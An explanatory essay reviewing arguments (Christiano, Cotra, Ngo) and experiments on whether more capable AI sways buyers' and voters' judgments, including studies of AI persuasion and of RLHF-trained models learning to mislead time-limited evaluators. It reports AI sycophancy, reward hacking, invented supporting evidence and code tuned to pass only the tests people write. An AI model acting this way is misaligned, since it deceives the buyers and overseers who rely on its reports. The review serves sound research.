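# Whether more capable AI systems make their buyers' judgments easier to sway

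## The argument, the replies and what would decide between them

People and firms that pay for AI systems also judge how well those systems serve them, often with the systems' own help. For example, a firm might use an AI assistant to answer customer complaints. When the subscription comes up for renewal, the manager reads in monthly summaries written by the assistant that nearly every complaint ended well, and renews. The summaries may be accurate, but nobody at the firm has read more than a handful of the letters, and the manager would probably have renewed on the same summaries even if the work had been mediocre.

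This matters because a common reason for being relaxed about AI, that markets will reward well-behaved systems, assumes that buyers' judgments track quality. ("Buyer" here means whoever chooses, pays for or rates the product, whether a consumer, an employee or a firm.) The reasoning is that customers want honest, useful assistants and will leave companies that sell something else. But where a seller can raise buyers' opinion of its product without improving it, competition rewards that as readily as it rewards real improvement.

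Both sides agree that presentation sways buyers. They disagree about the effect of a wider capability gap, which is the difference in knowledge and skill between an AI system and the person who judges its work. One side expects sales and ratings to become less reliable signs of quality as the gap grows. The other expects buyers to keep up, partly because much of what AI does is easy to test and partly because buyers don't judge alone.

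### Profit as a stand-in for value

Much of the pessimistic case goes back to *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). It contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages, count which ones work and send more of those. There is no similarly quick way to measure whether you are helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice. Likewise, it is easier to measure whether someone feels less uncertain than whether they know more. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and Christiano thinks machine learning widens the gap, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies as long as it has a number to maximize.

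In commerce the number is profit, which society uses as a measure of value to consumers. This works tolerably well while the easiest way to get people's money is to sell them things they are glad to have. But eventually, Christiano predicts, the pursuit of profit "mostly means manipulating consumers", along with capturing regulators, extortion and theft. His example of investors is closer to the case of the firm with the complaints assistant. The investors want their money to have an effect in the world, but they end up with advisers "who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

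In Christiano's account, this happens gradually. For a while people notice the problem, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to judge unaided, and fixing it also requires automated trial and error aimed at something measurable. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the underlying technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay describes what he thought most likely if they don't.

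In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, the researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrated an extreme version of the capability gap with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can ask the candidates for their plans and pick the one that makes the most sense to an eight-year-old, or try out several candidates and keep whoever made the child happiest. A candidate who cares only about pleasing the child in the short term, whom Cotra calls the Sycophant, does well on both tests. (In current research, sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.) Cotra also asks what happens when people catch a model doing something that only looked good, such as a financial adviser that puts clients into a Ponzi scheme, and penalize it afterward. The model might become honest, or it might get better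 at covering its tracks, and if it covered them well enough, it isn't clear how anyone would tell.

Cotra stipulates that the child sees no résumés and can't check references, but real buyers can do both. Much of the dispute is about how much that helps.

### Ngo's objection

About two years after the essay appeared, the AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed it in a long exchange with Christiano. Christiano had argued that organisations which pursue measurable goals tend to outcompete those that don't. Ngo replied that this holds only where success depends on people who look at easy metrics, rather than on reality. In his examples, a company that optimises for revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that optimises for sustainable growth, and a company that optimises for short-term customer retention loses long-term retention. On this view, the complaints eventually reach the manager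 by some other route, and the vendor with the rosy summaries loses the account.

Christiano answered that long-term success is easy to measure too. Firms want to earn money, add users and survive for decades, and they can count all of it. So the penalty for short-sightedness, by itself, only pushes the vendor towards whatever keeps customers for years, which may be good work or a more durable impression of good work. He added that he wasn't assuming fiercer competition than exists today. In his account, the change is that measurable goals become easier to pursue relative to everything else.

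Ngo had a better version of the objection, based on the cost of feedback. Developers train AI on feedback cheap enough to collect in bulk, but people judge a deployed system using far more expensive feedback, which he expected to include whole academic disciplines studying its effects. He argued that a system trained to please a rater for a minute has had no practice at fooling a year-long evaluation, and that trial and error over years is too slow to teach it how. Christiano found the distinction useful but thought the difference was smaller. He expected developers to train their systems as best they could to do well on the expensive evaluations, and he thought it realistic to gather ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans. Subscription renewals look like this kind of data, since a vendor with thousands of corporate customers collects thousands of year-long evaluations whether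 or not it intends to.

The exchange narrowed the disagreement without ending it. Ngo finished "much more sympathetic" than he began. Christiano granted that the outcome depends on how the habits a model learns in training carry over to longer and less measurable tasks. His essay had glossed over this question, which he regarded as empirical and still open.

### What the optimists say

One reply is that AI improves mostly where people can check the result. This reply depends on a difference between two ways of training a model.

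In training on human approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model towards answers with a high predicted rating. This strengthens whatever raters like, and they may like an answer because it is right or because it sounds confident. In training on checkable rewards, an automatic test replaces the rater. The model attempts a proof or a program, and developers adjust it towards attempts that pass a proof checker or a set of unit tests (short scripts that run the code and compare its output with the correct one). How persuasive an attempt sounds doesn't affect whether it passes. If most of the recent gains come from this kind of training, capability can rise a long way without any matching rise in the ability to please, and buyers can run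 the same sort of test themselves.

How much of the market this covers depends on what people buy. Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a bookshelf, before paying, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. They can't tell even afterwards whether a credence good, such as a car repair, was what they needed. An AI subscription usually combines all three. Buyers can read its price on the website and learn from a week's use whether its code runs, but they may never find out whether its advice on a lawsuit was what the client needed.

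Training on tasks people can check might still help with the last of these if its effects spread to tasks they can't check. Cotra reports that optimists expect a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them to stay reasonably honest where they can't, while pessimists don't expect this. A model that has learned to write working code from unit tests may also write the report on how the project went, which no unit test checks.

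The optimists' other reply is that buyers don't judge a product alone. Reviewers, competitors and regulators watch it too, and a vendor risks its reputation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology, argues in remarks reproduced by the publisher O'Reilly that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize, make a related argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They dispute the claim that humanity gets only one try at making superintelligent AI safe, and point out that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They attribute this to OpenAI releasing models, seeing what went wrong and patching it in the next version, rather than to a theoretical breakthrough.

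That record is evidence, but it covers only the problems that somebody noticed. When a chatbot insults people, they quickly share screenshots. If it leaves them slightly too pleased with mediocre work, they give it good ratings, and a company that looks for problems in its ratings will not find this one. Barnett and colleagues list sycophancy among the most plausible future risks, along with reward hacking, which is scoring well on a test without doing the task it was meant to measure. Reward hacking is also a problem for the reply about checkable outcomes, because a system that passes the check may not have done the job.

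### Four links

For the pessimists to be right about the future, four things have to hold together:

1. More capable systems are more persuasive.
2. Their persuasiveness goes into buyers' judgments of the product itself.
3. Buyers don't notice, or don't allow for it enough.
4. Correction from outside lags behind.

The claim that persuasiveness rises with capability is the easiest to study, because researchers can have similar people talk to weaker and stronger models and measure how much their opinions change. That claim alone doesn't establish much about buyers, since a model that can change a voter's mind about taxes won't necessarily sway a buyer when it reports on its own work.

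Something has to direct a capable system's skill toward swaying its buyers' judgments. A seller might do this on purpose. Training on human approval might do it without anyone intending it, because raters who like a confident account of finished work will teach the model to give one. But a seller might train against it if enough customers would leave when they found out.

Whether buyers find out is a separate question. In the early days of computing, the mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimisation method to plan his own diet, and the computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up after several more rounds. People who doubt Christiano's story can point to this example, because the optimiser had the wrong target and its user saw at once that the result was absurd.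 A flattering summary is harder to notice because it looks exactly like what the manager hoped to read. But buyers know that sellers exaggerate, and one who expects every summary to be a little too favourable can discount them all.

As for correction from outside, Ngo expected that if people proved easy for AI to manipulate, protective tools would become as common as spam filters, though he wasn't sure that defence would have the same advantage it has against spam. The researcher Rohin Shah commented under Christiano's essay that it seems to assume human reasoning stays as strong as it is today, when people could use better AI to reason better. A buyer with an independent AI auditor faces a smaller capability gap. But rivals discipline a seller only if customers are willing to leave. When users protested at losing the "personality" of an OpenAI model, Narayanan described such changes, in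 the O'Reilly piece, as "a whole new switching cost". If customers stay because they like a product's manner, they have less reason to switch to a rival that does better work. And with credence goods, reviewers may be no better able than the buyer to judge quality, which is why economists have run experiments on whether reputation protects anyone in such markets.

### Level and trend

Even if AI products sway their buyers, it does not follow that they do so more and more. A steady level of influence would be a familiar nuisance, like advertising, and markets function with a good deal of advertising in them. A rising level, however, would undermine the case for trusting the market with more capable AI.

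In 2019 the researcher Tobias Baumann wrote that people and organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and asked Christiano why powerful AI should make this worse. Christiano answered that machine learning, as currently practised, largely consists of trying a bunch of things and doing more of what works, which favours whatever one can score. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way. On his account, then, the trend depends on how developers build and train the systems, and different methods could stop or reverse it.

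### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show how the pieces interact. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that a buyer's verdict on a product, on a scale where 1 is excellent work, is

Verdict = c × checkable quality + (1 − c) × (uncheckable quality + m)

Here c is the share of the work that the buyer can easily check, and m is the persuasion effect, the part of the verdict that comes from how the product presents itself and its work. Without m, the formula gives the product's actual worth. In this example, c is 0.7 and the buyer is choosing between two products.

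| | Checkable quality | Uncheckable quality | m | True worth | Buyer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Product B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

The buyer picks A, the worse product. An m smaller than 0.3 could have led to the same choice. The true difference between the products is only 0.025, and 0.3 of m enters the verdict, so any m above 0.025 / 0.3, or about 0.083, is enough. The buyer's loss is also small, because it equals the true difference. In general, when one product has a persuasion effect of m and its rival has none, a buyer who chooses wrongly between them can lose at most (1 − c) × m, which is 0.09 here.

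In the bracket, a point of extra m raises the verdict by exactly as much as a point of extra uncheckable quality. A seller who experiments with the product and keeps whatever wins renewals will therefore raise the sum of the two by whichever route is cheaper, and may never learn which it was. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's argument, and it doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive.

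If both products have an m of 0.3, the buyer puts A at 0.87 and B at 0.895 and correctly chooses B. When every product has the same persuasion effect, buyers still rank the products correctly, but they overvalue all of them and may buy when they shouldn't. If the firm's own staff could do the work at a true worth of 0.85, for example, the firm would buy B expecting 0.895, get 0.805, and have done better to keep the work in-house. Rankings of AI products could therefore be sound while the whole category sells for more than it is worth. A buyer who knew the usual size of m could correct for it, and then only differences in m between products would do harm.

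The trend depends on both the products' persuasiveness, m, and the checkable share, c. Suppose the next generation of products is twice as persuasive, so that m goes from 0.3 to 0.6, while c rises from 0.7 to 0.85. The overstatement, (1 − c) × m, stays at 0.09. If c rose slightly further, buyers would judge better than before despite the more persuasive products, and if it rose less, they would judge worse. So neither evidence that m is rising nor evidence that AI is getting better at mathematics is enough by itself to settle the matter.

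In practice, c is the share that buyers do check, which may be well below the share they could check. The manager at the start could have pulled fifty letters at random and phoned the customers. Reading the summaries was quicker, and as the summaries get better, there seems to be less reason to phone anyone.

### What would settle it

The most direct test would keep the buyers and tasks the same and vary the capability of the AI. Researchers would record how good the buyers thought the work was, measure its quality separately, and see whether the gap between the two grew with capability. Satisfaction alone would not settle the question, because stronger systems mostly do better work and both sides would expect satisfaction to rise. To test the optimists' reply about reputation, the buyers would also need reviews, rivals to switch to and time to regret a purchase, as real buyers have. If the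 gap still grew, that would be strong evidence against the optimists. If it held steady or shrank, the pessimists could still point to distortion, but not to distortion that grows with capability.

Such a study is hard to run on credence goods, because researchers, like buyers, can't easily establish what the work was worth. They usually get around this by picking tasks where they know the answer and the buyer doesn't. This gives a clean measurement, but only for work that somebody can check.

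## Persuasion experiments across generations of models

Researchers have mostly used politics to test whether more capable models are more persuasive. Participants read a message or chat with a model that argues for a policy, then rate how much they agree with the policy. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement between them and a control group, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of the evidence comes from Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, and collaborators, who have made broadly the same measurement on successive models since 2024.

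### Larger models and single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 24 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models of early 2024. Each model wrote three short arguments on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read one of these, an argument written by a human, or nothing.

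A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, with the effect rising by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion therefore adds as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, at the top of the range, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

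A logarithmic curve has no ceiling. Persuasiveness rises by the same amount each time a model's size is multiplied by the same factor, and developers tend to multiply the size of their models. The case for a ceiling came from the researchers' attempt to explain the curve. They scored the messages for what they called task completion, meaning whether the text was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. When they adjusted for this score, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Length, readability and emotional or moral language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

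A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose that any competent message moves readers by 8 points and a garbled one has no effect. A small model that writes competently half the time averages 4 points, and a large model that always does so averages 8. The large model looks twice as persuasive, but its competent messages are no better than the small one's. It also can't become more persuasive by writing competently more often, and the leading models in the experiment already had the top score for task completion.

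*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), a preprint by the same researchers, described "an imminent ceiling". The published version says only that further scaling "may not much increase" the effect of single messages. The caution is sensible, since the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The result suggests that one source of gains had run out for messages that people read once and can't reply to. It can't show that capability is irrelevant to persuasion, because staying on topic is itself a capability.

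### Conversations and post-training

In their next experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. GPT-4o's messages moved people by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, so the ceiling still looked plausible for single messages a year later.

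Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a conversation more persuasive. "Post-training" in the table below means everything developers do to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.19 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
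| Persuasion post-training, open models | 2.32 |
| Persuasion post-training, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

For the persuasion post-training, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and the second model picked one. The second model resembles the rating predictor used in training on human approval, but it predicts opinion change instead of ratings. This method raised Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The researchers put the largest gain from post-training at 51% and the gain from the best prompt at 27%.

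Making models bigger does little to make them more persuasive, but size is only one part of capability, and buyers are also affected by everything else developers change. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and seven months apart, yet the newer one was more persuasive by a larger margin than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not published what it changed.

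However, the trend was uneven. Among models that commercial developers had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable association between persuasiveness and scale (0.32 points per tenfold increase, 95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3, the largest by their estimate, moved people by 9.05 points, less than the 11.76 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o. This fits Christiano's view that the trend depends on how developers train their systems, and nobody can therefore infer a model's persuasiveness from its general ability.

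The more persuasive settings also made the models less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and rated 81% of them accurate. When they told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by a similar amount. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

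The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product of packing in more claims. It may also be avoidable, because another training method, imitating successful conversations, raised the models' accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing their persuasiveness or significantly increasing it.

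### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

A separate group at Yale, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants in total. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the researchers measured the share of people who agreed with the model's position afterward.

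On immigration, the models of August 2025 raised that share by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the video figure is weaker evidence because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, and the researchers substituted an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. In that study, which used Claude 3.5, the same group had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer models also had more time to persuade than the videos, which lasted a minute at most. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model.

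Anthropic's Claude models came first in both experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 generally came last. In November the pooled effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Grok 4 had performed well on other measures. At its release in July 2025 it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about double the score of an OpenAI model released that April.

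Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness. Their two experiments can't isolate the effect of capability, because in August the models argued a fixed side to everyone and in November they argued against whatever the participant already believed. But Grok 4 took part in both, which allows a rough comparison. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points to 6.0 from August to November, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. Both changes are consistent with the paper's conclusion, but the margins of error are about as large as the changes. I would like to see the experiment repeated with old and new models side by side.

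### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Comparisons with campaign videos don't show whether a skilled person in the same chat window would persuade as well as a model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, they compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with increasingly strong human persuaders. Some were the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 amateurs. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers also took part, and had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

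| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, estimated separately for each experiment, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in these contests reliably beat the AI's average.

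The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Holding the AI to human length and speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the conditions the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Word for word, the AI was therefore about as persuasive as a very good debater, and its lead came from getting many more words in.

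In the last experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. They worked with a British canvassing firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude Opus 4.6 about 21 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4 for the human persuaders. The researchers also found no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

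These contests are better evidence of how persuasive models are than of whether they are becoming more so. The models beat every kind of person they faced, but their average effect of about 13 points is not far above the 11.8 points GPT-4o had reached in early 2025. The comparison is loose because the issues and instructions differed, but it should still have shown a jump in persuasiveness as large as the jump in other abilities, and it doesn't.

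### The prediction about self-interest

Before most of these results appeared, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that both tasks involve a good deal of unavoidable error, and that people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve.

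Political opinions don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Participants lose nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 53, and changing their minds about the minimum wage may be in their interest or have no bearing on it. Donations are a closer test because they are acts and cost money. But Narayanan and Kapoor discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. A £1 bonus is an even weaker test, and someone who gives 21 pence more to Save the Children may be happy to do so.

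The donation experiment doesn't contradict the literal prediction, but it seems to weaken the reasoning behind it. If trained people were near the limit of persuasion, a model should not have raised three times as much as professionals working for a cause they knew well. There might be a limit specific to persuading people against their interests, but Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain why a limit holds there when it didn't hold for opinions and donations.

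In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct quiz answers while a chat partner argued for one of two options. On some questions the partner was told to argue for the wrong option, so following the advice cost the participant money. Participants followed wrong advice 45.7% of the time when it came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.4% when it came from a human, who earned a bonus for persuading them. Some would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice, so the ten-point difference is more informative than either figure.

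In the quiz, people did act against their own interest, and an AI that is now old was better than humans at getting them to. The human persuaders had a financial motive but no training, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that trained humans would do as well as the AI. Their prediction may also cover only people who know that an act will harm them. In that case the quiz doesn't count, because the participants thought they were picking the right answer. The unwitting case is the important one for the dispute about buyers, because a manager who wrongly believes the work is good will waste the firm's money without knowing it.

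*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, holds that the prediction is "already being falsified". It cites a study in which GPT-4 out-argued people in debates when it knew something about them, and several cases of suicide or attempted violence after long involvement with chatbots. Neither quite tests the prediction. Participants in the debates had nothing to lose by changing their minds. In the other cases people did act severely against their own interests, but it is hard to establish how far the chatbot caused what happened, and there is no comparison with a trained human.

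The tie at human speed suggests that persuasion by text is one of the cases where speed is decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines outdo people in such cases, as in chess, but think they are rare. They also admitted that they weren't sure how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience in the case of persuasion. Their prediction about trained humans applied especially to teams with simple automated tools, whereas the debaters worked alone and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A team with a bank of ready-made arguments might have done better. But a seller's AI need not be limited to 51 words every 92 seconds, so the unrestricted contest is more relevant to a buyer.

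### When information persuades

If models persuade by supplying information, their persuasion isn't obviously objectionable. A voter who changes her mind after hearing 37 relevant facts seems to be doing what voters should do. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that such persuasion could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces. Buyers, too, often need more information than they have, and explaining its work in detail may make a product better.

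The effect doesn't seem to depend much on whether the information is true. In the contests with experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People were responding to something like the sheer amount of material, which a language model can easily produce.

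Accuracy wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose the complaints assistant handled 400 letters last month, and its summary accurately describes thirty satisfied customers in detail. The manager would still get the wrong impression if another hundred customers were furious. In the earlier formula, information belongs in m to the extent that it would have raised the verdict just as much if the work had been poor.

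That test is demanding, but people sometimes pass it. In the quiz, they followed Claude's advice 88.6% of the time when it was right, almost twice as often as when it was wrong. Having some knowledge of their own helped them judge the advice.

It is also not settled that information is what persuades people. Chen and colleagues used the same facts-and-evidence instruction and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their conversations, explicit sources and numbers were not significantly associated with changes of opinion, while urging people to take a concrete action was strongly associated with them. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won because it expressed more conviction than people did, but such language didn't explain the AI's advantage in the contests with experts. These findings are mostly correlations,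 and different models may persuade in different ways.

### From a policy to a product

Some of this probably carries over to buyers. An assistant that reports on its own work can produce far more text than the buyer has time to check, and the political experiments suggest that volume alone makes a case more convincing. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue, and 5.4 among those who knew more. A manager who has never handled a complaint is like the less knowledgeable participants. The difference is what one would expect if a wider capability gap made people easier to sway, but both groups faced the same models, so it isn't evidence about what happens as models improve.

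Among the Yale group's models, the most persuasive had a pooled effect about 60% larger than that of the least persuasive. If models differ roughly this much when they describe their own work, the difference could change which product a buyer picks.

Other features of the experiments make buyers look more gullible than they are. Participants had no reason to suspect their partner of selling anything, and in the contests with experts the researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or a machine. They heard only one side of the argument, and their answers had no consequences, whereas a manager who overrates the complaints assistant may eventually hear from angry customers. Experience also seems to help. Over the ten questions of the quiz, people grew less willing to follow Claude, but no less willing to follow human partners. The effect of a single conversation fades within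 months, but a buyer who gets a monthly summary will see twelve of them before the annual renewal.

It is also risky to infer people's actions from their stated opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask participants to sign real petitions, which raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second experiment. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. With only eight strategies and fairly similar results for signing, the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship between changing opinions and gaining signatures. Still, the product that buyers rate most highly may not be the one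 they renew. Signing also took little effort, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the result may apply better to customers deciding whether to renew than to strangers deciding whether to buy.

The largest difference is that all these models had instructions to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) criticizes earlier work in general for this, since everyday conversations with AI involve no such instruction. A firm that buys a complaints assistant doesn't ask it to argue for its own renewal, and the vendor may not either. The experiments show what a model can do when told to change someone's opinion. Whether an ordinary product uses that ability when it describes its own work depends on what its training rewarded.

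## Experiments in which approval and accuracy part

Training a model on human approval may unintentionally teach it to persuade, since raters can mistake a convincing wrong answer for a right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods. They tracked whether each answer was correct, whether a person with limited time thought it was correct, and the automatic score that the training maximised.

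### Three minutes for an argument, ten for a program

In the first task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They used two scoring models, one that imitated people who had judged such arguments before and one that imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. They could consult the passage, and a correct verdict doubled their pay.

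In the second task, a coding model wrote programs for algorithm problems, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the code. In a pilot study, people had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's roughly 34 official tests. This crude score correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

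| Task and training score | Change in approval (points) | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judges | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from easy mistakes dropping out and hard ones remaining. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

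Before training, the model often argued badly for its wrong answers, sometimes starting by defending one option and ending by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked better. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with what looked like quoted figures for the British and Australian economies, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

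The trained model's incorrect programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They also contained fewer of the obvious slips that students look for first. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. Training had improved the programs mainly on the few things that people check, even though working code is supposed to be the standard example of a checkable outcome.

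### The same training with a better reward

Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, given only when a model chose the correct option or passed all the official tests. The models then gave correct answers more often, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the flawed scores.

This supports the optimists' reply about checkable rewards. It suggests that the misleading answers came from what the developers rewarded and that training a model harder doesn't by itself make it mislead people.

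However, approval rose only slightly under the accurate reward, and in some cases fell. On the reading questions, the model learned to pick the right option but not to explain it well, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A seller who kept whichever version customers approved of more would have kept the misleading one.

### A failed replication

The reading results turned out to be weaker evidence than they looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. They traced this to the training code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that about 87% of the cut stories no longer contained enough to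 answer the question. The scoring models were given no story at all. Because the trained model usually couldn't find the right answer and the scoring models couldn't have recognised it, training could reward almost nothing except a persuasive argument.

Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the score, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the score rose. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original effect. The choice of model or prompt must have mattered too.

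They reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena scorer and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming experiment has a milder form of the same problem, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect. The students' results are therefore the better evidence that training on approval can mislead people, although they come from ten students and a small model.

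In a reply printed with the longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had withheld the story from the scorer to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Such buyers exist, but it is less common for the AI not to have read the document either. Their original paper had mentioned neither restriction.

Neither version of the experiment reproduces a capability gap between the model and its scorer. In the original, both could read little of the story, and in the corrected version, both could read it. Training a model that reads the whole story against a scorer that reads very little of it would be a closer match.

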